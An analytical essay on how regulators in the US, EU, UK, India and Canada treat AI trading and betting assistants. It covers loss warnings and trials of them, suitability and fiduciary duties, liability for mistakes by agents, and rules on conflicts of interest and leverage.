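The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, warned the public in a January 2024 advisory, "AI Won't Turn Trading Bots into Money Machines", that AI can't predict the future or sudden market changes, and that promises of guaranteed or unreasonably high returns are a sign of fraud. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) gave similar advice in *Using Artificial Intelligence for Investing*, a 2025 leaflet from CONSOB, Italy's securities regulator. The leaflet particularly warns about apps that charge high fees for "stock signals" and claim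 to predict prices accurately. Neither document places any duty on the companies that sell these tools.

Debevoise reported in October 2025 that the SEC planned to pursue cases of AI-related fraud against private investors. That December the SEC sued three supposed crypto trading platforms and four investment clubs, alleging that they had taken at least $14 million from people they attracted with supposedly AI-generated tips.

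Regulators can prove such cases because the claims are specific. A company that says "our users earn 5% more" must be able to support it. Robinhood's "even greater edge" includes no figure, and American courts often treat vague boasts as ordinary sales talk. Rules against false claims can stop companies from advertising AI or profits that don't exist, but they don't make an honest company reveal that its customers are losing money.

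### India's warning at every login

India has the largest real-world example of a loss warning. Since 1 July 2023, *Risk disclosure with respect to trading by individual traders* (2023), a circular from the Indian securities regulator SEBI, has required brokers to tell customers that nine out of ten individual traders in equity derivatives lose money. The warning must fill at least half the screen, and customers must acknowledge it before continuing. NSE, one of India's two main stock exchanges, told brokers to show it at every login and when a customer signs up for derivatives.

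The table's figures come from Patankar and Rath (2026), *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)*. The number of traders is for the whole market, but the other columns cover only customers of 15 large brokers, who make up about 90% of traders.

| Year to March | Individual traders | Share that lost money | Combined net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5.1 million | 90.2% | ₹408 billion |
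| 2023 | 6.7 million | 91.5% | ₹657 billion |
| 2024 (warning began in July 2023) | 9.6 million | 91.1% | ₹748 billion |
| 2025 | 10.6 million | 90.9% | ₹1,118 billion |
| 2026 | 8.8 million | 87.7% | ₹917 billion |

The number of traders grew by 43% in the year the warning began, compared with 30% the year before. The average loss per trader fell that year from about ₹113,000 to ₹87,000, but rose to ₹114,000 a year later. Millions of newcomers had joined, and if many of them traded small amounts, that alone could explain the fall.

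Trading finally declined in the year to March 2026, after the government had raised the tax on derivatives trades and SEBI had increased the minimum contract size and restricted weekly contracts. The timing suggests that these changes did more than the warning, which had been on screen for well over a year. Patankar and Rath don't claim to have shown cause and effect. No comparable group of Indian traders went without the warning, and trading might have grown even faster without it. But the warning didn't stop a boom, and someone interviewed in Rediff's *Retail losses in derivatives is a concern* (2025) came to much the same conclusion.

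The warning is also out of date. In July 2026, *For investor's attention*, a page from Zerodha, one of India's biggest brokers, still carried figures from 2021–22. It puts the average loss of a losing trader at close to ₹50,000. Patankar and Rath put it at about ₹147,000 for the latest year. Their figure for 2021–22 is also higher than Zerodha's, at about ₹130,000, perhaps because the earlier study used a different sample. A European broker would have had to recalculate its loss rate more than a dozen times since India's warning began.

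### Why people ignore the average

The dean of India's National Institute of Securities Markets argues in NISM's *The minds inside a derivatives account* (2026) that each trader thinks the average describes someone else. Of the traders who had lost more than ₹1 million between 2021–22 and 2023–24, 88% continued trading, the same share as among those who had gained more than ₹1 million. Among traders with small gains or losses, only 53% to 55% continued. Of the big losers who continued, over 95% lost again. Business Today's *93% of individual traders incurred losses in equity F&O during FY22-FY24* (2024) similarly reports that in an earlier SEBI study, more than three-quarters of losing traders continued after consecutive years of losses.

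This behaviour fits the argument but doesn't prove it. Nobody asked these traders how they rated their own chances, and some may have known the odds and been desperate to win their money back. The sports bettors in the Stanford experiment are stronger evidence, because they remembered their losses and still expected to do better.

Traders' optimism also casts doubt on NISM's main proposal, which is to show them their own profit and loss at every login. NISM sensibly recommends randomised trials before making any of its ideas compulsory.

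### Trials of warnings

The wording and form of a warning make a considerable difference. In *Enabling DIY investors to make more informed, deliberate decisions* (2026), Canada's investment industry regulator (CIRO) and the Behavioural Insights Team describe a trial with nearly 3,000 Canadians. Participants had an imaginary $10,000 to invest and could open accounts for crypto, options and margin trading (trading with borrowed money). Everyone saw the standard risk disclosure. Some also had to tick a box to accept the risks, some saw a possible loss in dollars, and some took a short quiz.

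| Added to the standard disclosure | Opened an options account | Answered a question on options risk correctly | Left the study early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 23% | 20% |
| Tick-box | 57% | 31% | 23% |
| Loss in dollars | 46% | 24% | 21% |
| Quiz | 40% | 26% | 30% |

The tick-box improved people's understanding of the risks but didn't change what they did. The example in dollars added almost nothing to their general understanding but still deterred many of them. Across all three products, the dollar example and the quiz each reduced the number of accounts opened by 16%, and people who saw either one put about 10% less money into risky investments.

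The result for the dollar example is more reliable than the result for the quiz, because three in ten people left the quiz group before the end. If those who struggled with the questions were also keen to open accounts, their departure made the quiz look more effective than it was. Neither method had a visible effect on the most aggressive investors, who are also the most likely to want an agent that trades options overnight, but the trial included few of them.

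Like the tick-box, India's pop-up states a general fact and asks for a click. CIRO's researchers also found in focus groups that people stop noticing messages they see often.

The European warning has not been tested as cleanly. Finance Magnates reports that about 48% of Polish retail forex traders made a profit in the first quarter of 2019, ten percentage points more than in the second quarter of 2018, just before the European measures began. But caps on leverage took effect at the same time as the warning, and some of the traders most willing to take risks reportedly moved to brokers outside the EU. Either could have raised the share in profit even if the warning had no effect.

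Warnings for gamblers have a similarly mixed record. Experiments by the psychologist Philip Newall and colleagues found little benefit from Britain's general messages about gambling responsibly. But British gamblers understood a label better when it said that a game keeps 10% of the money people bet than when it made the equivalent statement that the game pays back 90%. A parlay builder could likewise state that the sportsbook expects to keep $1.70 of a $10 bet.

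Warnings can also put people off investments that would benefit them. Gathergood, Quispe-Torreblanca and Stewart (2024), in *Risk Disclosures and Investor Behavior*, registered a trial on a stockbroker's website to test this. One group of visitors saw the usual message that investments can fall in value. Others also read that shares usually earn more than cash savings over the medium term, and some of them saw evidence for this. The registry entry has no results, but the trial shows that a broker can test its warnings on real customers in a few weeks.

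An AI assistant is well placed to give the kind of warning that worked in Canada, because it has the details of the trade the user is about to make. CIRO's researchers drafted an example for a call option that has a strike price of $52.25 and costs $10.05 per share. It tells buyers that they will lose their whole investment if the share is at or below $52.25 at expiry, and will break even only at $62.30. The focus groups found such messages promising, but the trial didn't test them at the moment of trading. An assistant could undo the warning's effect by adding a cheerful remark about the share's prospects, so a test should cover the whole conversation.

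### What a provider could publish

People need to see an assistant's users' results to judge whether it is worth using, because they can't judge that from a warning about one trade. The table outlines an annual statement for a trading assistant, with made-up figures.

| What the provider publishes | How it calculates the figure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users with a net loss | Includes everyone who used the assistant in the past 12 months, even briefly, after all costs | 72% |
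| Median net result | Half of users did better and half did worse | −$140 |
| Change in trading | Median turnover in the year before and the year after people started using the assistant | From 1.5 to 4 times the account |
| Similar customers without the assistant | The same figures for the same period | 65% lost, median −$60, turnover steady at 1.5 |

Costs must include data subscriptions and model charges, even if these never appear in the trading account. For assistants that mainly trade shares, the provider should also disclose how many users earned less than they would have in a broad index fund, because nearly everyone can make money when the market rises sharply.

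A sportsbook could publish the same table for its betting assistant, replacing turnover with the amount staked and adding the share of stakes that went on parlays. That would answer the question about parlays that FanDuel's public figures on AceAI leave unanswered.

The app itself needs only a sentence or two, such as "72% of people who used this assistant last year lost money. Similar customers without it lost less often." The second sentence may matter more, because users who expect to beat the average can dismiss a loss rate but will find it harder to explain why similar people lost less often without the product. No trial has tested whether this comparison would change anyone's mind.

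Small providers would have trouble producing reliable loss rates. If 70 of an assistant's 100 users lost money, the long-run rate could plausibly be between about 61% and 79%. With 1,000 users, the margin shrinks to about three points either way, though it is wider if many of them follow the same picks. A regulator could set a minimum number of users and have smaller providers display the loss rate for the underlying product, much as ESMA does for new CFD brokers.

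New assistants have no track record, and established ones change their models every few months. A company could call each update a new product and start again with a clean record. To prevent that, the record should continue through updates and give the date of the latest one. Users can then see that most of the results came from an older model, which is less misleading than seeing no results.

Many users have several accounts. The European method counts accounts, so it can record one person as both a winner and a loser, and counts of Polymarket wallets have the same problem. India's regulator, SEBI, can count each investor once, because each has a tax number that links their accounts across brokers. An American broker can't see what its customers do elsewhere, but it can combine the accounts they hold with it. Keeping these records isn't an unreasonable burden, since SEBI already requires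 large brokers to keep data on each customer's profits, losses and costs for at least five years.

Comparing users with non-users is the hardest part, because people choose whether to use an assistant. Providers could solve this by giving it to randomly chosen customers first, which companies that release products in stages could do cheaply. Otherwise, they can match each user with a similar non-user, the method Barber and Odean used, but users who had already decided to trade more would still distort the comparison.

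The regulator should specify in advance whichever method it prefers and have an outsider check the calculation. There are many reasonable ways to choose a comparison group, so a provider that is free to choose can try ten and publish the result that makes its assistant look best.

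## Advice and suitability duties: who owes them and what they require

Customers who see a published loss rate must decide for themselves what to do about it. Advice and suitability duties make the firm share responsibility for that decision. It must learn about its customers before recommending anything, and may recommend only what suits them. The provider of an AI assistant owes these duties only if it falls inside the regulatory perimeter, meaning that its activities are ones a regulator supervises.

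Suppose someone has $5,000 in savings, owes $4,000 on a credit card at 22% interest and asks an AI agent to trade options overnight. The debt costs $880 a year. Paying it off from savings would end that cost and give up about $160 a year in interest, if the savings account pays 4%. To do as well, the options strategy would have to earn 22% a year on the same $4,000 after all costs, and it could lose all of it. A competent adviser would tell this person to pay off the card, but people can get such an agent in many ways that don't require anyone to ask about their debts.

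### When information becomes advice

The US Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers anyone in the business of advising others about securities, or issuing reports on them, for compensation. Debevoise notes that the provider of a tool that generates investment advice could meet this definition, and that the operator of a tool built to place trades for others could count as a broker. The adviser definition is broad enough to cover a newspaper's stock column, so Congress excluded the publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications with a general and regular circulation.

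The Supreme Court considered how far that exclusion reaches in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe had lost his registration as an adviser after several convictions, one of them for misappropriating a client's money, but he kept publishing investment newsletters. The Court let him continue because every subscriber got the same newsletter, not advice tailored to their portfolio. The Court reasoned that Congress had meant to regulate personal relationships between advisers and clients, where an adviser can abuse the client's trust.

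A weekly email of AI-chosen shares that goes to every subscriber looks a lot like Lowe's newsletter, but a chatbot that reads a customer's holdings and answers questions about them does not, even if the same model wrote the email. The makers of general chatbots argue instead that they aren't in the business of advising on securities. Katanich's *Personal finance and AI* reports that OpenAI told Euronews ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, trained to offer information on financial decisions and leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. No American court seems to have ruled on whether that is enough.

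The rules for commodity advice, which covers futures and event contracts, make a similar distinction. Commodity trading advisors normally have to register with the CFTC, but since 2000 it has exempted those who neither direct clients' accounts nor tailor their advice to a client's positions or circumstances. The CFTC created the exemption after a federal court held that forcing publishers of impersonal advice to register violated their freedom of speech. Exempt advisors are still banned from fraud. An agent that trades event contracts without asking for approval would seem to be directing clients' accounts, so whoever legally counts as the provider of its advice might have to register.

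In the EU, the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID) defines investment advice as a personal recommendation about a particular financial instrument. A recommendation is personal if the firm presents it as suitable for the person or bases it on their circumstances, and doesn't address it only to the general public. "Buy this Ford option, since you can afford to lose $200" is therefore advice. "Most options buyers should expect to lose money" is information, because it doesn't recommend a particular instrument to anyone. "Keep three months' spending in cash and put the rest in a broad share fund" also usually falls outside the definition, because it doesn't name a fund.

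Britain uses the same test for most firms that already have a financial licence. For everyone else it keeps an older, wider definition, under which advice on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment can need a licence even if it isn't personal. So on paper, an unlicensed software company has less freedom than a bank to discuss a share.

### What a firm must find out

Regulation Best Interest applies when an American broker recommends a security or investment strategy to a retail customer. The SEC adopted it in 2019 to replace a weaker suitability standard. The broker must have a reasonable basis to believe the recommendation is in that customer's best interest, given the customer's age, finances, other investments, experience, goals, need for cash and tolerance for risk. The broker must also consider costs and reasonably available alternatives, and its recommendations together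 must not amount to excessive trading. The duty applies at the time of the recommendation, so unless the broker has agreed to monitor the account, it doesn't have to warn the customer if the investment later becomes unsuitable.

A registered investment adviser has a fiduciary duty to serve the client's interests with care and loyalty throughout the relationship. The client can't waive this duty, but the contract can narrow the service it applies to. Coinbase Advisors' *Form CRS* (2026), the crypto company's summary for customers of its AI adviser, states that the firm must act in the client's best interest. The firm advises on crypto, shares and derivatives, but it doesn't monitor clients' accounts. Its staff periodically review the language model's outputs, so they might notice a general fault in the advice but not that a particular client is running out of money.

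European and British firms that give personal recommendations or manage a client's portfolio must assess suitability. They have to ask about the client's knowledge and experience, finances (including the ability to bear losses) and aims (including tolerance for risk). If the client won't answer, the firm can't make a recommendation.

A lighter check, the appropriateness test, applies when a customer buys a complex product, such as an option, without advice. The broker has to find out only whether the customer has the knowledge and experience to understand the risks. Someone who understands options but owes more than they own would therefore pass without a warning. If the customer lacks that knowledge and experience, the broker must warn them, but they can usually go ahead anyway.

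American brokers don't have to apply a general appropriateness test, but they do have to apply one for options. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees brokers, requires them to find out about a customer's finances, aims and experience before approving an account for options trading, even if they never recommend anything. How well this check works depends on the people or software running it. In 2021 FINRA fined Robinhood $57 million for several failures, including its use of barely supervised "option account approval bots". The bots had approved customers under 21 who claimed more than three years' experience of trading options.

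Robinhood accepts that some of its suggestions are recommendations. According to its *Regulation Best Interest Disclosure*, it asks customers about their experience, finances, outside investments, aims, time horizon and attitude to risk before it suggests a first investment. It then recommends a mix of four broad funds. Robinhood therefore assesses customers most thoroughly before they buy the kind of diversified portfolio that is least likely to ruin them.

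### Is the agent like a friend?

According to Roberts, Robinhood's view is that hosting agents isn't financial advice, and that acting on an agent's suggestion is like acting on one from the internet or a friend. Consistent with this view, Robinhood classes the agentic account as self-directed and says on its product page that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" third-party agents.

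The comparison is fair for an outside agent. If a customer connects ChatGPT to a Robinhood account and ChatGPT picks a terrible option, Robinhood has carried out an order it did not suggest.

The comparison with a friend is weaker for the agents inside the app. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, in the version for employees testing the product before release, describes the agent as "a first-party experience". An outside company supplies the language model, while Robinhood supplies the tools, skills, interface and connection to its trading system. The agent also remembers the customer's holdings and earlier conversations to personalise its behaviour. Unlike most friends, it has a live view of the customer's portfolio and works through a company that earns money when the customer trades. The final customer terms may differ from the test version.

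The same agreement states that Robinhood "does not author or endorse" the agent's responses. This wording closely follows FINRA's approach to outside content, which makes a broker responsible for material it has endorsed or helped to prepare. Robinhood can argue that it did neither, but a regulator could answer that giving a model its instructions, data and tools amounts to helping prepare its responses.

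Whether these duties apply to an agent depends largely on what the customer asks for. An agent that follows the customer's own trading rule is doing clerical work, while one that picks the shares is much closer to giving advice. The SEC hasn't defined "recommendation", but under its guidance a message is more likely to be one if it is tailored to a customer and reads as a call to trade. A list of shares chosen for a particular customer, with a button to buy them, fits that description well.

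The SEC said in 2019 that a broker with unlimited discretion over a customer's account is acting as an investment adviser. If a customer turns off trade approvals and the agent's choices legally count as Robinhood's, Robinhood could therefore become a fiduciary. Robinhood has defended a narrow meaning of "recommendation" before. When state regulators proposed that the term include featuring or promoting a security by any means, Robinhood (2023) objected that this would leave "a gaping hole" in the exception for trades that customers choose themselves.

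American regulators have repeatedly said that existing duties apply whatever the technology. FINRA devoted a new section of its annual oversight report (FINRA, 2025) to generative AI, and Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs* quotes its reminder that its rules and the securities laws "continue to apply" when firms use such tools. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (Atkins, 2026), the SEC's chairman rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new regime and said that "firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". Debevoise likewise writes that blaming generative AI is not a defense.

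These statements establish that a broker's recommendation is still a recommendation if software wrote it, but they don't refute Robinhood's argument that the recommendation isn't the broker's. Atkins's word "deploy" fits the in-app agents better than outside ones, though he was giving his own views in a speech weeks before Robinhood opened its platform to agents. FINRA is still gathering information. Its *Emerging Trend in GenAI* lists agents that execute trades among the kinds FINRA has observed and invites firms to send feedback for future guidance.

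On 23 June 2026, Foster and Sherman (2026) and other House Democrats sent the SEC 13 questions, including whether a customer's use of a third-party agent relieves the broker of any duties, when an agent's developer would have to register, and whether the developer must act in the user's best interest. They asked for answers by 31 July. The blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public reply by 13 August.

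A company can choose whether to offer an AI product that owes customers a fiduciary duty. Coinbase customers can put the same question to two AI products and get a fiduciary's answer from only one. Coinbase says the first, its AI adviser, belongs to a firm registered as both an investment adviser and a commodity trading advisor. The second, Coinbase for Agents, launched on 11 June and lets ChatGPT or Claude trade in a separate sub-account, The Defiant reports.

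### Chatbots outside the perimeter

European and British regulators have mostly warned the public about general chatbots. In a leaflet published by CONSOB, ESMA tells investors that public AI tools are not obliged to act in their best interest, and that users may have no ombudsman to turn to if something goes wrong. According to Katanich, ESMA says that no publicly available AI tool is authorised to give investment advice.

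A tool that has no authorisation may still need one. ESMA's leaflet describes chatbots that ask about a user's finances, aims and tolerance for risk and then suggest investments that seem tailored to that user. A human who did that for a living in the EU would need a licence. ESMA adds in a footnote that it isn't offering a legal classification and that each service needs its own assessment, so the leaflet leaves open whether chatbots fall outside the law's scope or are breaking it.

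The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, doesn't regulate AI-generated financial information, but 44% of people in its research thought it did, according to City AM's *Use AI for investing at your own risk, warns watchdog*. Nearly a third expected they could get compensation if the AI's advice went wrong.

The FCA asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to examine how AI will change the market, and published his review, *AI and the future of retail financial services*, on 6 July 2026. The FCA reports that 20% of consumers surveyed for the review said they would be likely to use AI that acts on its own within goals they had set. The first of the review's seven recommendations is to "secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter", according to International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase of AI-driven change*.

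The Mills Review has not changed the regulatory perimeter. In International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, a lawyer at Norton Rose Fulbright explains that it calls on the FCA to consider an urgent review of the perimeter. A colleague adds that Mills isn't proposing an immediate crackdown on large technology companies. CMS's *The Mills Review* reports the review's judgement that the existing framework is broadly sound but likely to come under strain as people delegate more to AI.

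A&O Shearman, another law firm, expects the Consumer Duty to remain unchanged for firms that are already regulated. This British rule requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to avoid causing them foreseeable harm, even when they give no advice. A British broker that hosted an agent would therefore find it harder than an American one to argue that it was not responsible for the results.

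In 2012 ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, took the view that a firm is managing a client's portfolio if it automatically executes trading signals in the client's account with no action by the client. By the same reasoning, a European broker that ran an agent without requiring the client to approve its trades would be managing the client's portfolio and would have to assess suitability, unless the client's rules left the agent no discretion.

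### The customer with $5,000

The table applies these rules to the customer with the card debt. "Claim" means what the customer could complain about if the strategy lost money.

| Route to the options strategy | What the firm must ask about | If the strategy doesn't fit | Possible claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| US broker, self-directed account | Finances, aims and experience, before allowing options | May refuse options trading, but needn't judge each trade | Improper approval |
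| US broker that recommends it | Full investment profile | Must not recommend it | Not in the customer's best interest |
| US registered adviser | Finances and aims, kept up to date for the agreed service | Must not recommend it | Breach of fiduciary duty |
| EU or UK broker, no advice | Knowledge and experience | Must warn, may accept the order | Missing test or warning |
| EU or UK adviser or portfolio manager | Knowledge, finances, aims, ability to bear losses | Must not recommend it or trade it | Unsuitable advice or management |
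| General chatbot, used on its own | Nothing, in practice | May decline to help | Little beyond the company's own terms |

If Robinhood is right that its agents don't make recommendations, the top row applies. The customer answers the options questionnaire once. If the customer has no other assets or debts besides the savings and the card, truthful answers would show a net worth of about $1,000, and a careful broker would refuse to approve options trading. A customer who leaves out the debt or exaggerates their income could be approved, and after that no rule requires anyone to compare the agent's trades with the customer's circumstances.

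If Robinhood is wrong, it has to compare the strategy with the alternatives before recommending it. An overnight options strategy would probably fail that comparison for a customer paying 22% on a credit card. The customer could still trade options on their own initiative, because even the stricter duty controls only what the firm suggests.

The European broker in the fourth row might never learn about the customer's card debt, because the appropriateness test doesn't cover debts. The American options check is stricter for this customer, at least as written.

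### Who pays for an agent's mistake

The customer normally bears the loss, whoever owes the duties. A firm that gave suitable advice doesn't have to compensate a client just because prices fell. Finder (2026) compared the terms of five American platforms in *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* and found that all five leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer. According to Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*, the stockbroker Public makes its users responsible for judging whether a strategy suits them, and Webull makes its users responsible for checking every order.

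The Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which insures American brokerage accounts, covers up to $500,000 per customer, but only when a broker fails and customers' assets go missing. It doesn't cover losses from bad advice or a fall in prices.

An agent can lose money by misreading instructions as well as by making bad investments. In February 2026 a crypto bot named Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small tip but sent its entire holdings, worth about a quarter of a million dollars by its own report. A broker's agent could make a similar mistake by reading "$200 of Ford" as 200 shares, which would cost $2,400 at $12 a share. According to Finder, Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did. That should at least establish that a mistake occurred, but it doesn't oblige Robinhood to pay for it.

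Under the employee version of Robinhood's agreement, trades placed without approval are final and binding. An automation can run as often as every minute, and pausing it doesn't cancel orders it has already sent. Users who switch approvals off accept that they may not see quote and disclosure information, "whether or not its display or delivery is required by law". Robinhood excludes liability for investment losses as far as the law allows, and a dissatisfied tester can stop using the agent. An agent trading with borrowed money could lose more than the user put in.

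By contrast, Cortex, an earlier Robinhood assistant, couldn't trade options, and its February 2026 terms required the user to tap a button to confirm each order. A user who had checked the price and quantity on the screen had less reason to complain that Cortex had misread the instruction.

American law voids any contract term that waives a broker's duties under the Securities Exchange Act, so Robinhood can't escape Regulation Best Interest by having customers agree that the agent's suggestions aren't recommendations. But the SEC didn't give customers a new right to sue under that regulation. Most would have to take their complaint to arbitration, which may not be worth the effort over a $3,000 loss.

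Users are even less likely to get compensation from the model's developer. A customer of the in-app agent deals with Robinhood, and the developer can argue that it supplied a general tool. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, cover software, but they compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for trading losses.

### Betting and event contracts

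None of these duties applies to a sports bet, which is not legally a security or a derivative. FanDuel designed AceAI not to recommend specific bets. That choice could determine whether a broker owed a best-interest duty, but a sportsbook owes no such duty even if it recommends bets.

A suitability rule would also fit betting badly. An adviser can recommend a share fund because the client needs money for retirement and the fund is likely to provide it. Almost every sportsbook bet loses money on average, so hardly any would pass as a way to meet a financial goal. The law treats betting as entertainment, and regulators try to keep out children, people who have excluded themselves and people in serious trouble.

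Britain goes somewhat further: since February 2025, its gambling companies have had to check for signs of financial distress, such as bankruptcy or unpaid debts, once a customer's net deposits exceed £150 in 30 days. This check could flag the person with $5,000 if they had already defaulted on the card, but not if they were making the payments. It also doesn't cover the bet itself, so an assistant may offer the customer a parlay of ten outcomes as readily as a single bet.

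British courts have been reluctant to impose a wider duty. Graham Calvert, a greyhound trainer, lost about £2 million after the bookmaker William Hill failed to honour his request to stop taking his bets. He sued, and in 2008 the Court of Appeal rejected his claim. William Hill had taken on a duty to exclude him, but the judges concluded that he would have ruined himself with other bookmakers anyway. A user who sued over a betting assistant could also struggle to show that they would have avoided their losses without it.

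Event contracts fall between financial and gambling regulation. A contract that costs 40 cents and pays $1 if a team wins is financially the same as a 40-cent bet to win 60 cents. In the United States, the CFTC supervises it as a derivative, although several states argue that it is gambling and needs a state licence. In Britain, betting exchanges offer much the same thing under gambling licences.

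The contract isn't a security, so neither Regulation Best Interest nor the Investment Advisers Act covers it. The rules for commodity advisors may, but they mainly concern registration, disclosure and fraud. Futures brokers must ask private customers about their income, wealth and experience and explain the risks, but they have no general duty to check that a trade is suitable. Robinhood's *Disclosure Library* lists separate risk disclosures from its derivatives arm for customers with low incomes and for those with little experience. Someone with $5,000 and credit card debt might therefore get an extra risk disclosure and still be able to buy the contract.

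### Would these duties end cheap advice?

The main objection to wider duties is that they would deprive people of help they can't get elsewhere. GPT-5.2's sound advice on saving, described earlier, cost its users almost nothing. If OpenAI had to conduct a full suitability assessment before discussing an index fund, it might refuse to discuss one. British firms welcomed the Mills Review partly because it identified ways AI could cut the cost of advice, according to Investment Week's *FCA’s AI review welcomed as opportunity to close 'advice gap'* (2026).

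There is some evidence for this worry. Robinhood doesn't offer its recommended fund portfolios to residents of Massachusetts. The state holds brokers to a fiduciary standard, which it successfully defended in court against Robinhood in 2023. Robinhood doesn't say why it excludes the state, but if the stricter duty is the reason, it has deprived new investors there of a sensible suggestion while leaving them free to pick options for themselves. In Britain, even telling someone to "pay off the card first" can require a licence, because advising a borrower on how to clear a particular debt may count as debt counselling.

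On the other hand, Robinhood offers the same recommendations elsewhere under the best-interest rule, with no advice fee and a minimum investment of $20. Coinbase's adviser is a fiduciary and also charges no advisory fee, although its affiliates earn money when clients trade. Software can collect information about a client's debts, savings and goals in a minute, and a chatbot with access to the account already has some of it.

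Human review would make cheap advice expensive. Debevoise recommends that a qualified professional evaluate AI-generated advice before a firm acts on it. If the review takes ten minutes and the reviewer costs $60 an hour, it adds $10 to each recommendation. That is tolerable for a $50,000 pension but too much for a $20 purchase. Firms could instead test the assistant on thousands of invented customers, some with card debts, and have people review only unusual or risky cases.

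Suitability duties don't guarantee that advice is tailored to the client. In *Retail Financial Advice* (2017), Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues found that the risk in Canadian clients' portfolios depended more on which adviser they had than on their own age, risk tolerance and other characteristics. The advisers had to collect information about their clients, but many seem to have given them all much the same portfolio. An AI adviser could technically comply in the same way, by asking clients questions and making little use of the answers.

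A sensible compromise would make the duty depend on what the assistant does. A chatbot should be able to explain an index fund or recommend an emergency fund without a licence, because neither can do much harm. Britain has moved in this direction with "targeted support". The FCA published rules in December 2025, with effect from April 2026, that let firms suggest products to groups of people in similar circumstances without a full personal assessment. Mills also proposes a public-interest AI service to help people manage their money.

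The provider of an agent that chooses and places options trades should have more duties. Before the agent starts, rules could require the provider to ask about debts, emergency savings and how much the customer could afford to lose, and to refuse to run the strategy if the answers clearly rule it out. This would cost the provider very little per customer, and the person with $5,000 would at least hear about the card.

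The duty would also have to cover the broker's connections to outside software. Otherwise a customer the in-app agent turned away could connect another chatbot to the same account, leave out the debt and ask again.

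## Conflicts of interest, leverage caps and other product limits

A limit on an account applies to every agent the customer connects to it, whatever the customer has told the agent. If a broker caps leverage at five to one, no chatbot can exceed that. Such limits protect people who ignore warnings or lie on questionnaires, but they also restrict people who know what they are doing. Regulators have capped leverage for private traders in several countries since 2010, so there is evidence about the effects. Regulators have had less success in stopping companies from designing software around their own revenue.

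### The SEC's attempt to remove conflicts

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule for brokers and investment advisers whose software influences investors. The vote was 3–2, according to JD Supra. The proposal, *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), covered any algorithm, model or similar method that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes". This included large language models, software licensed from another company and even a spreadsheet that helps choose a mix of investments. The proposal didn't cover a web page that only shows a customer's balance or a chatbot that resets passwords.

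A firm would have had to check whether such software took the firm's interests into account when dealing with investors, and whether it put them ahead of the investors' interests. If it did, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect. The rule would have covered notifications and design features that prompt people to trade, as well as recommendations, so Robinhood could not have avoided it for its in-app agents by arguing that they don't give advice.

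American rules often let a firm deal with a conflict of interest by disclosing it. The SEC thought disclosure might not work for software that interacts with investors so often and keeps learning about them, because an accurate disclosure could be long, technical and constantly changing. Customers can easily understand that a firm earns money when they trade, but it is much harder to explain that its app has learned when each of them is most likely to trade and times its messages to match.

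The SEC's example of harm was its 2022 case against Charles Schwab, whose robo-adviser charged no advisory fee. According to the SEC, the portfolios held a preset share of customers' money in cash to guarantee an affiliated company a certain amount of revenue, and Schwab didn't tell customers this. Cash lowers returns when markets rise, so the service could cost customers a lot even without a fee. Schwab settled the case.

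The SEC also pointed out that firms can already measure such conflicts with A/B tests. Suppose a broker gives half its customers an agent that ends every answer with a suggested trade, and the other half an agent that only answers. If the first group trades 40% more but earns no more after costs, the suggestions benefit only the broker, and the broker should remove them.

The industry mainly argued that disclosure is enough. In 2021, responding to an earlier SEC request for comments, Robinhood said that conflicts are nothing new in finance and that investors can navigate them if firms disclose them adequately. Firms also objected to the breadth of the 2023 proposal. 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration* reports that the Insured Retirement Institute, a trade group, complained of "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens". This objection has some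 merit, because firms would have had to examine and document many harmless spreadsheets. A rule limited to software that suggests or places trades for retail customers would avoid most of that work.

The SEC (2025) withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025 and would have to issue a new one to pursue the rule. The rule would have covered only brokers and advisers, not sportsbooks or the makers of general chatbots. It also wouldn't have stopped brokers from earning money on each trade. The EU has gone further on that point by banning payment for order flow, with the last national exemptions ending in June 2026. But a European broker that charges commission still earns more when its customers trade more.

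### The Consumer Duty and the EU's ban on manipulation

Britain's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, comes closer to what the SEC wanted. It requires financial firms to avoid foreseeable harm, act in good faith and support customers in pursuing their financial objectives. The FCA's guidance treats exploiting customers' behavioural biases as a failure of good faith. Firms must also monitor how customers fare. If a broker's records showed that customers who switched on overnight trading lost twice as much as similar customers who didn't, the broker would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

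The duty sets no limit on how much an agent may trade, and it doesn't protect people from losses on risks they understood and accepted. Customers can complain to the Financial Ombudsman but can't sue a firm for breaching the duty. The duty doesn't cover sportsbooks, which have a different regulator.

The EU's AI Act applies to every industry, including gambling. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Act also bans AI that causes such harm by exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's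 worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

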